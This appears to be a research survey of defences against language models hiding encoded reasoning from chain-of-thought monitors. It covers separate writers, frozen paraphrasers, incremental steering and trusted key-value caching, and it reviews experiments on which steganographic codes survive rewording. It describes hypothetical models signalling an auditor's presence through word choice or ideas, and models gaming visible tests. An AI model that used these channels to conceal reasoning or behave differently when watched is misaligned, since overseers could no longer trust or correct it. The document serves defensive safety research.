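Splitting the reasoning and the answer between two models becomes awkward when the answer is long or has consequences. Any model can copy a number from the end of a calculation, but if the answer is a large program, a weak writer will introduce mistakes unless the reasoner drafts nearly all of it, and then the writer does little more than edit. In an agent, the answer includes commands that change files or send messages, and the developer has to decide whether the weak model or the reasoner should choose them. If the reasoner does, part of the output is again the reasoner's and is exposed to the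 pressures that the split was supposed to keep away from the reasoner.

Using a weak model as the writer doesn't rule out a small code either. After enough joint training, even a very small model could learn that one of two synonyms means an auditor is asking, though it would struggle with a long message in a complicated encoding.

The writer's access to the question matters as much as its ability. In Schulz's version, the writer also reads the remark about the auditor, so it could report 160 without any code, just as the combining call in factored decomposition could. Hiding the question from the writer would prevent this but would reduce accuracy, as Viteri and colleagues measured on some tasks.

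### What two models cost

Two models need memory for two sets of weights. The writer also can't use the reasoner's key-value cache, which was computed with different weights, so it has to process the question and the reasoning from the beginning.

Marks and colleagues put the upper limit at twice the computation of a single model. A developer could always run both models on every token and keep the output of whichever one is supposed to be writing. Take a question of 500 tokens, 10,000 tokens of reasoning and an answer of 500 tokens. One model processes 11,000 tokens in all. With a split, the reasoner processes 10,500 and the writer 11,000, or 1.95 times as many. The delay grows by less than that, because most of the writer's work is reading, which is fast. If the writer needs only a tenth of the computation per token, the total is about 5% above that of a single model. (These figures ignore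 the extra cost of attention in long contexts.)

Training runs with two models of the same size took 30% longer for the same number of attempts at the island puzzle with the judge. The researchers had not tried to speed up these runs, and they expected a smaller writer to shorten them.

The split's effect on ability is less certain. Kokotajlo expected models trained with protections of this kind to be safer but less capable than models trained without them, and he expected companies to be tempted to drop the protections for that reason. Marks and colleagues' experiments with the split measured how often a word survived, and don't show whether two models answer hard questions as well as one.

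### Reasoning summaries in current products

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat products, the model that does the reasoning also writes the answer, using the same weights and with the full chain of thought in its context. Even if a second model writes the reasoning summaries, those are for display to the user, so these products don't use separate models for the reasoning and the answer.

A summariser relieves one kind of pressure on the reasoning, because a company that shows customers a separate summary doesn't need to train the raw reasoning to be presentable. But raters still judge the answer, and their judgements change the weights that produce the reasoning, through both kinds of spillover. The summariser also does nothing about private codes, because the model that writes the answer doesn't depend on the summary, so the answer is the same even if the summary misses a hidden message.

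One comment on the research note sketched how a company could go further. The flagship model would reason and reach a conclusion. A second model would read the reasoning and the conclusion and write the answer, and only this model would train on what users like. A third would summarise the reasoning for display and remove dangerous details, such as instructions for making biological weapons. A company that already passes its model's reasoning to a summariser would have part of this system. Users would notice this change more than a summary, because the second model has to read the reasoning before it can start the answer.

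## Using a reader that cannot learn the code

A reasoner and a writer that train together might develop a private code, which can start from a small chance difference in how the writer responds to two words. Suppose the reward favours a different answer when an auditor is asking, and the writer happens to give that answer 51% of the time after reading "sum" and 49% after reading "total". A reasoner that writes "sum" for auditors then gets slightly more reward, so training strengthens the habit. Once the reasoner has this habit, the writer gets more reward by responding to the word choice, so training strengthens that response too, and the gap can grow from 2 percentage points towards 100.

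If the developer freezes the writer, the gap stays at 2 points, so the reasoner gains almost nothing from using the code. It gains far more by writing things the frozen model already understands, which should mostly be ordinary language because that model learned to read mainly from human writing.

In the coin-flip experiment from *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, the model that wrote the coded reasoning gained 52 points of accuracy from it, while a model trained on the same task without code words gained about 4.

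A model with frozen weights can still work out a code from the text it reads. When the researchers gave two ordinary Qwen models more time to think about reasoning that used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, the models deciphered the words more often and benefited more from the text. Such a code is less worrying than a learned one, because a monitor of similar ability could also work it out.

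### Patterns the frozen reader already responds to

A frozen model may also respond to text that makes no sense to people. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts of two or five tokens that would help a frozen language model classify texts. The reward depended on how well the model did this. Many of the resulting prompts were ungrammatical gibberish, but they worked, and they kept much of their effect with other models.

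Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that optimized prompts consist mostly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in the training data. A small part of a model's internal activations is enough to distinguish them from natural text. A developer might therefore be able to detect crude cases, but a few odd patterns scattered through readable reasoning would probably be harder to find.

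Demski compares these patterns to the altered images that fool image-recognition systems. He expects training to reinforce any pattern that leads to the desired conclusion, whether or not people can read it. Rewarding the reasoning for being understandable wouldn't solve this, because understandable text can still contain the pattern. Another participant in the discussion replied that a model trying to inform a frozen one would probably do best to put more than 99% of the information in plain language. Demski was unsure and thought the answer depended on how much the model writes at a time and on how easy such patterns are to find, which researchers could measure.

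Plain language can cause the same problem. Freezing the reader would have made no difference in the loan experiment, because even the untrained model could interpret a negative tone.

### A frozen paraphraser between reasoner and writer

In the full version of Kokotajlo's design, which Schulz calls "Mind + Mask + Paraphraser", the reasoner reads the question and writes a chain of thought. A frozen paraphraser rewords it in several ways. The writer reads the question and one rewording, then writes the answer. The reward for the answer updates the reasoner and the writer but not the paraphraser.

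Only the paraphraser's wording reaches the writer. If the reasoner uses "sum" as code for auditors, the paraphraser may write "total" or "altogether", so the writer has no consistent signal to learn from. The paraphraser also discourages linguistic drift. If the reasoner starts using shorthand that the paraphraser can't follow, the rewording loses the content, the writer gets the answer wrong, and the reward falls.

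The writer can still learn, however, so the two trained models can develop a code from anything the paraphraser reliably preserves, such as the order of the steps. According to Schulz, jointly trained models have learned to communicate through a paraphraser intended to stop them.

The method therefore depends heavily on the quality of the paraphraser. Demski wants it to cover the alternative ways of expressing a thought so well that any unreadable pattern comes out random, and not to respond to such patterns itself. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that the paraphraser could do more than reword. For example, if the reasoning contains a 20-digit number with no clear source, the paraphraser could replace it with a random one. They also warn that a weak paraphraser may miss important things, while a strong one, such as a copy of the reasoner, may also be misaligned and collude with it.

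A developer could also train the paraphraser for this job before freezing it. In the coin-flip experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for rewriting the coded reasoning so that a model without the code words could use it, and penalised it if the original model's answer changed. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two readers. The paraphraser had put the hidden content into words that both models could use, rather than destroying it. The code had only four words, though, so the result is only weak evidence about subtler codes.

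#### How often to paraphrase

Kokotajlo's design rewrites the reasoning only once it is complete, which is too late to disrupt any private shorthand the reasoner used along the way. Sheffield and colleagues describe a remedy: rewriting the reasoning every step or every few steps.

Frequent paraphrasing takes a lot of compute. If the reasoning grows to 10,000 tokens and the paraphraser rewrites all of it after every 500 tokens, it writes about 105,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for a single rewrite at the end. The reasoner must also process each new version from scratch, because its cache was computed from the old wording. Sheffield and colleagues therefore expect developers to use frequent paraphrasing sparingly, for instance in important security applications.

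Spot checks would require fewer resources. A developer could run a sample of tasks with and without paraphrasing and look for substantial differences in the results. This might expose a model that needs hidden reasoning to sabotage many research papers, but it could easily miss one that uses hidden reasoning only once, to steal its own weights.

Marks and colleagues' experiments with separate reasoning and answering models show how the split affects the use of a penalised word, but they do not test whether adding a frozen paraphraser prevents a private code.

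### Handing over to a frozen planner

Caleb Biddulph's proposal, incremental steering, uses two planners that write reasoning one step at a time. One of them trains and the other is frozen. In each training attempt, the trained planner writes the first steps. At a random point, the frozen planner takes over and continues from the text so far. If the trained planner writes steps $s_1$ to $s_k$ for question $q$, and the attempt earns reward $r$, its weights $\theta$ change by

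$$\Delta\theta = r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s_k \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}),$$

leaving out the step size. An ordinary update would include all $k$ steps, but this one includes only the last step before the handover.

The restriction matters because the trained planner reads its own earlier steps. It could write a private note in the second step and use it in the fifth, and an ordinary update would reinforce the note whenever the answer was correct. Under incremental steering, training reinforces the second step only when the handover comes directly after it, and the frozen planner then has to interpret the note. Because the handover point is random, this applies to every step.

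In the auditor example, suppose the trained planner has started to write every running total ten too high. If it hands over after the second step, the frozen planner reads 93, adds the remaining numbers and reports 180 instead of 170. The attempt earns no reward, and it would fail the same way if the handover came at any other step. Choosing between "sum" and "total" would not earn extra reward either, unless the frozen planner already treats the two words differently. But if the trained planner works alone after training, it can still reread the remark about the auditor in the prompt and act on it without writing anything down.

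Schulz expects the method to limit how far the reasoning can be compressed and possibly to impair learning. One possible reason is that the update uses only one step from each attempt, even if the trained planner writes 20 before the handover. The frozen planner must also be able to finish the task. If the problem is too hard for the frozen planner, an early handover gets no reward, however good the last step was.

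#### A related method that has been tried

When Schulz described incremental steering in October 2025, nobody had implemented it. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar method with published results. The researchers trained small models to write advice for a larger frozen model, which then did the task. The reward depended on the frozen model's output, and training updated only the advisor. The researchers wanted to improve commercial models whose weights are not available, and did not test for hidden codes.

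They trained each advisor with a cheap frozen model and then gave its advice to a stronger one. The table shows each model's result without and with advice. For the coding tasks, fewer steps are better.

| Task | Frozen model used in training | Stronger model, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8 → 76.8 | GPT-5.2: 67.2 → 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material (similarity score) | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
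| Coding tasks (average steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |

The advice helped models that had not taken part in the training, so much of it must have been generally understandable. In the coding tasks, for example, the advisor learned to recommend searching for text in files instead of listing directories.

Other results suggest that the advisors also adapted to their reader. In one set of tasks, they had to learn what each user liked, such as the length of a review. With GPT-4o mini, their advice worked better than a prompt that listed everyone's preferences. That may be partly because the model had to find the right entry in the list, but Asawa and colleagues also describe the advice as tailored to get the desired output from GPT-4o mini. The advice worked less well with GPT-5 on two of the three tasks of this kind. This shows that an advisor can learn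 through training what a frozen model responds to, although tailored advice isn't a secret code.

### Trusted key-value caching

Schulz's own proposal, trusted key-value caching, changes the model's cache but not the text. If training has taught a model to give a phrase a new meaning, the keys and values it caches for that phrase can contain the new meaning. Trusted key-value caching replaces them with keys and values computed by a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning.

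At each step, both models process the newest token in parallel. The trained model chooses the next token, attending to the frozen model's cache for everything earlier in the context. The frozen model adds its own results for the newest token to that cache, so the trained model influences later steps only through the tokens it chooses. Training can still reward a chain of thought that leads the frozen model to compute useful internal results, but the frozen model would have to compute them from the text without having learned the code.

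A code could make the meaning of each sentence depend on the hidden meaning of the one before. A trained model with its own cache could build up an interpretation as it goes, but with the frozen cache it would have to work out the whole chain again at each new token, in a single forward pass.

Schulz acknowledges that a code simple enough to decode in one pass could survive. The auditor code is that simple, because the frozen model's cache records whether the text contained "sum" or "total", and the trained model can look this up at the last step and act on it. The cache also holds the frozen model's representation of "auditor" from the prompt, so the trained model may not need a code at all. The method is a better defence against long hidden reasoning than against a single hidden fact. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* found that models were far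 worse at hidden reasoning than at hiding messages, whether they learned from examples in the prompt, by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning. The method therefore adds protection against something models already do badly.

Running a frozen model of the same size alongside the trained one roughly doubles the computation per token. It shouldn't slow generation, because the two run in parallel, and the frozen model needs less memory in training because it requires no gradients. The two models start out identical, so the method doesn't reduce ability at first. But it may limit later gains, because the trained model receives all earlier text, even the question, through the frozen model's cache. Training can improve how the model uses that cache, but not how the earlier text is processed. Schulz offered no experiments, so nobody knows how large this loss would be.

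### During training or only at deployment

A safeguard used during training can push the model towards plain language, but it also gives the model many chances to find a code that gets past the safeguard. A paraphraser added only at deployment avoids this problem, because the model had no chance during training to adapt a code to it. Schulz suggests that if the model performs equally well with and without the paraphraser, this is some evidence that it doesn't rely on encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser produces a code, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible.

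A drop in performance is harder to interpret. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that paraphrasing removes expressions of doubt from the reasoning, which help models notice their mistakes and recover. Without them, the models reasoned more briefly and got more answers wrong. A developer who saw only the lower score might wrongly suspect a code. Steady performance doesn't rule out a code either, because a model can hide a remark about an auditor in its reasoning without affecting the score.

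Training can help a model cope with reworded reasoning. For Claude Mythos, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the finished model's reasoning and another on paraphrases of it. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the two performed similarly. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that this doesn't rule out a code, because the two would also perform similarly if the code survived paraphrasing or if the base model failed to learn it from the examples.

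A developer cannot simply add either of the other designs at the end of training. Incremental steering works only through the training update. A model that trained with its own cache would receive unfamiliar inputs if the developer suddenly replaced that cache with another model's.

Schulz proposes an experiment that could compare such methods. A model trains on programming problems and can see some of the tests that determine its reward, while others stay hidden. If its score rises on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, it has learned to game the visible tests. The researchers would then measure how long training can continue before a monitor reading the chain of thought fails to notice the gaming, and how much each method slows real improvement.

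### When the frozen model falls behind

A frozen reader doesn't improve while the model it works with keeps learning. Asawa and colleagues measured the effect on translation, using a 3-billion-parameter advisor and a 7-billion-parameter reader. The reader scored 31.2 before training, 39.0 with a trained advisor, and 42.4 when the researchers trained the reader instead. Leaving the reader frozen gave up about 30% of the gain from training it. On mathematics problems that a frozen model already handled well, a trained advisor did not significantly improve results.

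A reasoning model could save computation by developing compact notation, but a frozen reader can only use notation it can already follow. The design is meant to impose this limit, but the extra computation it requires gives developers a reason to abandon it.

A developer might instead update the frozen model from time to time. Replacing it with a recent copy of the trained model would restore its ability, but the copy would also be able to read any code that had developed since the last update. Fine-tuning the old model on the newer model's reasoning might also pass on the code, through subliminal learning.

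In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model picks up another's trait by training on its output, even though the output never mentions the trait. In the usual experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. The student sometimes says cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models.

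The effect requires the student to train on the teacher's output, not just read it, so a frozen paraphraser or planner can't acquire a trait this way, even if it shares the reasoner's base model. The writer in the three-model design does train, but on rewards for its own answers. It doesn't learn to imitate the reasoner's text as the student imitates the teacher's.

Even when a model does train on another's output, the effect seems fragile. It depends on the prompt as well as on LoRA. In one test, a student whose teacher had a preference for wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt. Before training, it named wolves 8.9% of the time. Earlier experiments did find the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but they used a fine-tuning service whose methods are not public.

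A model that only reads may also decode more if it comes from the same family as the writer. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Readers based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden content than readers based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, although stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

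A developer could use another company's model as the paraphraser or the frozen planner, since it should share fewer habits with the trained model. This wouldn't remove every pattern, because Deng and colleagues' gibberish prompts worked across models. The option isn't available with trusted key-value caching, where the frozen model's cache has to fit the trained model's layers.

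## Which hidden encodings get through each restriction

The table below compares the six designs on five kinds of hidden information. "Blocked" means the design removes the information, "weakened" means less of it arrives or it arrives less reliably, and "passed" means the design does little to it. A verdict counts as measured only if an experiment put a reader in roughly the position the design creates. The other verdicts are inferences from the procedures.

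The verdicts assume that every design recomputes its cache from text, that the isolated calls share their weights, and that a different model, which has not yet learned the reasoner's encoding, writes the summary. They also assume that all the information starts in the reasoning, because a model can reread a fact in the question wherever the question is still available.

| Hidden information | Reset | Summary by another model | Question removed | Isolated sub-questions | Separate writer | Frozen reader |
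|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in cached results | Blocked (inferred) | Blocked (inferred) | Blocked (inferred) | Blocked (inferred) | Blocked (inferred) | Blocked (inferred) |
| Code in word choice | Passed (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Passed (measured) | Weakened (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) |
| Code in which ideas or examples appear | Passed (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Passed (measured) | Passed (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) |
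| Private vocabulary | Passed (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Passed (inferred) | Passed (inferred) | Weakened (measured) | Weakened (measured) |
| Spread over a long text | Weakened (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Passed (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) |

Only four of the table's thirty cells are measured, and the rest are inferred. The first row is the safest inference, because recomputed results can depend only on the text that produced them. But it holds only at the handover, since a reasoning model with a separate answering model still has its own cache while it reasons.

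### Cells that need explaining

A context reset deletes much of the text but leaves the rest unchanged, so hidden messages in the remaining text can survive. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, copies of a model in a fresh context could read hidden messages when given the text and a description of the code. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a trained code stayed readable from the later part of a text alone, although light fine-tuning on unrelated examples largely erased the code from the model.

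The best evidence on removing the question comes from the original version of the loan task. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite loan applications and decide on them from the rewritten versions, while a monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal the nationality anyway. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, which repeated the task with a smaller model, the original model first signalled nationality through tone, which any reader could pick up. After much more training, it moved to a private code that nobody had supplied and that gave it an advantage over an untrained reader.

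Farquhar and colleagues change the model's incentive to encode information by rewarding each step with $r^I + r^A$, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The actual success of later steps never affects the reward for earlier ones, so a hidden signal that helps only at the end gets no reward. This prevented the encoding in the loan task without anyone having to detect it. However, the model also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems.

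When a model answers sub-questions in isolated calls, a code in word choice reaches a later call only if the call that splits up the task detects the code and passes it on. Ideas get through more easily because the splitting call determines which sub-questions are asked. Private vocabulary gets through because it carries part of the task's content and every call has weights that can interpret it.

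The separate writer's protection can gradually disappear, even though the last two columns look alike. In the coin-flip experiment from *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, a reader that knew two of the four code words got most of the benefit of the text, so a writer may benefit from a code before learning all of it.

The number of code words a reader doesn't know is a poor guide to how much of the benefit it misses. A reader that lacked just two code words missed 70% of the benefit when those were the only two the text used.

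A frozen reader can't learn a code through its weights, but it still responds to tone, as the untrained model in the repeated loan task did. It might also learn a code from its context. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights and no codebook could learn to communicate covertly through repeated exchanges, so a frozen reader is safer if it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones.

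### How much information survives rewording

The conclusions about summaries rest mainly on experiments with paraphrasers, since a summary by another model also rewords the reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made the first detailed measurement in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They first showed that a model could use its choice of wording as working memory. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree with users' politics, which it could work out only by finding which president had won an election in a certain year. The model learned to open its answer with one of 18 bland introductions, depending on the year, and then to use that introduction to choose a side.

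With this code, the model agreed with the users 80% of the time, up from 54% when it answered directly. Choosing the introduction at random gave no improvement, so the gain came from the information in the choice, not the extra text.

To measure how much hidden information a paraphraser removes, Roger and Greenblatt gave an encoder a random string of bits to hide in its answer to an ordinary question. A weaker model rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. In most tests, GPT-4 encoded the string and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the answer. The codes ranged from small biases in the choice of tokens, spread over the whole answer, to invented acronyms. They built the codes with ordinary programs as well as models to keep the estimate conservative.

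They converted the results into bits with a simple model in which a message arrives either intact or completely scrambled. If the message has $n$ bits and arrives intact in a fraction $f$ of the attempts, the capacity per answer is

$$C = n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1).$$

Here $h(f)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $f$, in this case the message arriving intact. A 30-bit message that arrives 5% of the time counts as 1.2 bits. This measure understates the capacity if some scrambled messages are partly right, but two other estimates gave similar results.

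Before rewriting, some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answer's quality. After rewriting, nearly all carried less than 2 bits, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, and only the codes that damaged the answers most carried more than 1 bit. Rewriting hardly affected the quality of mathematical answers, but on general requests it lowered by 8% the rate at which a judge preferred the answers.

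Roger and Greenblatt concluded that 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, but that rate is still enough for a short message. At four characters per token, Delethink's 4,096-token carryover is about 16 kilobytes, so a paraphraser that held encodings to this rate would leave room for roughly 49 bits, more than the 14 needed in the example of a familiar harmful plan with a starting time.

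They also identified content that a weak paraphraser can't safely change. If a model illustrates an abstract idea with an example, the choice of example may carry a message, and the paraphraser may not be able to produce an equally good alternative. In a program, the paraphraser may be unable to determine whether two function calls can be swapped. They suggested penalising unusual choices during training, such as passing over the standard example of a phenomenon.

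*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, a newer paper, found a less favourable trade-off when it tested two paraphrasers on six kinds of hidden code, including formatting and the choice between synonyms. The milder paraphraser failed to remove five of the six. The more aggressive one weakened the codes but damaged information needed for the decision in 12–24% of the summaries, depending on the code. A summariser that omits detail could have the same problem.

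### Messages carried by ideas

Zhou and May tested codes that a faithful paraphraser is supposed to preserve. A model solved a problem, divided its solution into steps, and rewrote each step to include or omit a certain kind of reasoning move, such as a warning that the approach might fail. Each step carried one bit, and a whole chain of thought carried about 4 to 6 bits. A paraphraser then reworded the text, and a decoder read only the reworded steps and a definition of the move.

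For comparison, the researchers had the models insert or avoid set phrases associated with the move. The table shows the percentage of messages that the decoder recovered in full after rewording.

| Model | Mathematics: moves | Mathematics: phrases | Science: moves | Science: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 53.6 | 17.8 | 99.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.6 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
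| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.4 | 11.6 | 91.9 | 82.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 66.4 | 43.4 | 89.4 | 76.3 |

The code in reasoning moves survived better than the code in phrases in every case. The phrases also did surprisingly well, probably because they weren't arbitrary. A paraphraser will usually replace "let's check" with another phrase that announces a check, which the decoder could still detect. The comparison therefore understates the advantage of encoding a message in ideas over encoding it in a choice between two synonyms.

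The three models tested at this stage recovered at least 95.5% of the messages before rewording, so most of the losses came from the paraphraser. Using MiMo to decode the other models' text made little difference, and sometimes helped. A separate writer could presumably use such a code too, once it had learned what to look for. Using MiMo as the paraphraser changed the mathematics results by between −38 and +29 points, so how well this defence works depends heavily on which model does the rewording.

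Zhou and May then told the paraphraser which reasoning move carried the message and had it remove that move. On the science questions, recovery fell from 99% to 41% for GPT-OSS, from 92% to 20% for Qwen and from 89% to 20% for MiMo. A yes-or-no fact would survive this better than a whole message, because MiMo's decoder still got about 63% of the individual bits right. If the model repeated the same bit in five steps and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 73% of the time.

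The experiments show that the channel exists, but not that a model would find it on its own, because the researchers supplied the code and the model received the whole message before it started rewriting. The researchers also didn't test whether a monitor would notice anything odd about the encoded text.

#### Would a summary or isolation remove the code?

A summary by another model should remove much of this code, because the next round needs the result of a step but seldom needs a warning that the step might have failed or a record of a check that succeeded. In the auditor example, the model could signal an auditor by checking that 83 − 42 = 41. A summariser would normally report 83 and leave out the check.

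As with the order in which it adds the auditor's list, the model could instead encode the message in a choice the summariser has to report, such as which of two equally good methods it has started to use. The summary then limits the model to one bit for each choice that still affects the remaining work, down from one bit per step, but this could still add up to a fair number of bits in long agent tasks.

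Isolation would keep this code out of the sub-answers if the system accepted only numbers as sub-answers, because a number contains no warnings or checks. The call that splits the question could still hide information in its choice of sub-questions. Nobody has tested the code from Zhou and May against either design.

### How well models can hide reasoning

These codes carry messages the model already has. Karpov tested separately whether models could hide a known sequence of numbers and whether they could solve a problem in hidden form. In the first test, 34 models answered everyday questions while encoding the sequence in the initial letters of their sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. On four-digit sequences, it got 92% of the numbers right and the whole sequence right in 54% of attempts. It encoded sequences of eight single digits perfectly, but at 50 digits it got only 12% of the numbers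 right.

A Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor that had not been told what code to look for missed nearly all of the single-digit sequences that Opus 4.5 encoded. Newer models tended to score higher on the task. The average rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, though some newer GPT models scored lower because they refused more often.

The results were different for hidden reasoning. Karpov gave five models arithmetic problems, equations and mazes that they could solve with a normal chain of thought but not by answering directly. This time the model had to answer an unrelated question in its visible text while working on the problem in a hidden code. An attempt succeeded if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when answering directly and after writing 400 full stops. Writing full stops gives the network extra computation but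 no text to reason in.

The success rate was at most 11% in each of the 18 combinations of model and task, and zero in most. Writing full stops was more useful than the code. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops but not covertly in code, and none the other way round. For GPT-5.4 mini, the counts were closer, at 14 and 11. These experiments used only prompting, so they can't rule out that training would produce the skill.

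#### What training changes

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* trained models on hidden tasks that required updating a small value repeatedly, such as tracking which of five cups hides a ball. The model recorded each value in the formatting of its answer to an unrelated question. The researchers compared this with two other tasks. In one, the model hid values that the prompt supplied. In the other, it did the updates in an obvious code, with no unrelated question to answer.

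Eight leading models first tried the tasks with instructions and examples. Several could accurately hide values they were given without a monitor detecting it. When they had to calculate the values themselves, they usually got the first few right and then did no better than chance. They had probably calculated those first few inside the network before writing them down, without using the hidden text to reason.

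Reinforcement learning gave the same result with Qwen3.6 35B. The model learned the obvious code almost at once and how to hide supplied values within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps, it still recorded only 69% of the calculated values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also fine-tuned six models on correct examples, so that the models didn't have to discover the behaviour themselves. Where this worked, learning hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide supplied values. On one task, Inkling-Small needed 3,000 steps for hidden reasoning and 1,100 for hiding supplied values, while Qwen needed 10,200 and 500. GPT-OSS 120B and another model had not learned hidden reasoning on the same task after about ten times as many steps as they needed to learn to hide supplied values.

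The one clear exception was a version of the knapsack problem in which the visible task was to try many arbitrary selections of items. The model could record its hidden value by including or leaving out a certain item in each selection. GPT-5.5 kept track of a yes-or-no value over 24 steps from instructions and examples alone, and 92% of its final answers were correct, compared with 46% when it answered directly. The other eight models failed, but Qwen3.6 35B learned a nine-step version in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning.

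Qwen3.5 397B learned to use the supplied code even when the reward depended only on the final hidden answer, while the smaller Qwen did not. When the researchers changed one recorded value, most of the successful models carried the error forward, which is good evidence that they were reading the hidden text rather than just writing down values they had worked out elsewhere.

### Why computing in code is harder than passing a message

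Suppose $m_k$ is the $k$th part of a known message, and $c_k$ is the choice in the text that carries it. The model only has to produce $c_k$ from $m_k$ while continuing the visible text. To keep a running result $s_k$ in hidden form, it must also recover the previous result from $c_{k-1}$ and combine it with the next input $x_k$:

$$c_{k-1} \to s_{k-1}, \qquad s_k = F(s_{k-1}, x_k), \qquad s_k \to c_k.$$

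*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* suggests that all of this is hard because it has to happen in the same forward pass as the visible task. The knapsack result fits this explanation, because an arbitrary selection requires hardly any thought about the visible task. The experiments did not test it directly.

Errors also accumulate. If a model completes each hidden update correctly 95% of the time, it gets through 20 updates without a mistake only 36% of the time. The model can repeat a message that never changes, so a later copy can make up for an earlier mistake.

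Designs that cut memory therefore protect strongly against hidden calculations that run through many resets, but only weakly against a fixed fact, such as whether an auditor is asking the questions. To carry that fact across a reset, the model only has to recognise the signal for it and write the signal again. This is probably closer to hiding a value it was given than to hidden reasoning. Resetting more often would give the model more chances to lose the fact, but wouldn't require it to calculate anything.

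A model may be able to do very short hidden calculations without writing them down, since the models that failed at hidden reasoning still got the first few values right. It can do such a calculation within one step and pass on only the result. Shorter chunks don't prevent this.

The exception suggests that a defence could instead target the arbitrary choices in whatever text crosses the boundary. Agents make many of these choices when they name variables or order lists. Ordinary software could sort the lists, rename the variables and enforce a standard layout before the next step reads the text. For the auditor's list, requiring the model to add the numbers from left to right would remove the signal in which half it adds first, without reducing accuracy.

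It is uncertain how long hidden reasoning will stay difficult. Only larger or more capable models managed the knapsack task under the hardest conditions, and the newest OpenAI model in these experiments was GPT-5.5, which is older than Astra. The researchers lacked the computing budget for large reinforcement-learning runs on the strongest models.

### A test for the inferred cells

Researchers could settle most of the inferred cells by teaching a model a known code, applying each restriction, and measuring how many hidden bits get through and how well the model still does its visible task. No published study seems to have done this for resets, isolated sub-questions or a separate writer. The coin-flip experiments come closest, but they compared readers and paraphrasers, and every reader had the whole text.

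The visible tasks would need answers that a program can check, and enough steps for several resets or sub-questions. At the start of each task, the model would receive a random message unrelated to the answer. The experimenters would remove the message before the first restriction took effect, so that the model couldn't reread it in a later step. Separate copies of the model would each learn one encoding: a code in word choice, a code in the choice of ideas, a private vocabulary, or a code spread over a long text. For the cache, a random passcode like the one in the *MEMENTO* experiments would be enough.

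Each copy would first work without restrictions, to confirm that it had learned its code. The experimenters would then apply one design at a time and ask the last step for the message. If a fraction $e$ of the individual bits came back wrong, and the errors were independent and equally likely for zeros and ones, an $n$-bit message would have delivered

$$n\,\big[1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)\big] \text{ bits.}$$

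This is $n$ when every bit is right and zero when half are wrong. A 20-bit message with 10% of its bits wrong would deliver 10.6 bits of information.

The experiment would have to include one-bit messages as well as long ones, because a design that destroys most of a long message may still let a single fact through. Small leaks take many tasks to detect. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a reader that is right 55% of the time from one that is guessing, the experimenters would need about 780 tasks.

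Measuring accuracy on the visible task is no substitute for counting recovered bits. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* illustrates this with a cipher that changed the words in some reasoning but left the numbers alone. Other models could still find the answers from the text about as well as before, so a check based only on the answers would have found almost nothing hidden. But they became much worse at spotting remarks in which the original model said it knew it was being tested.

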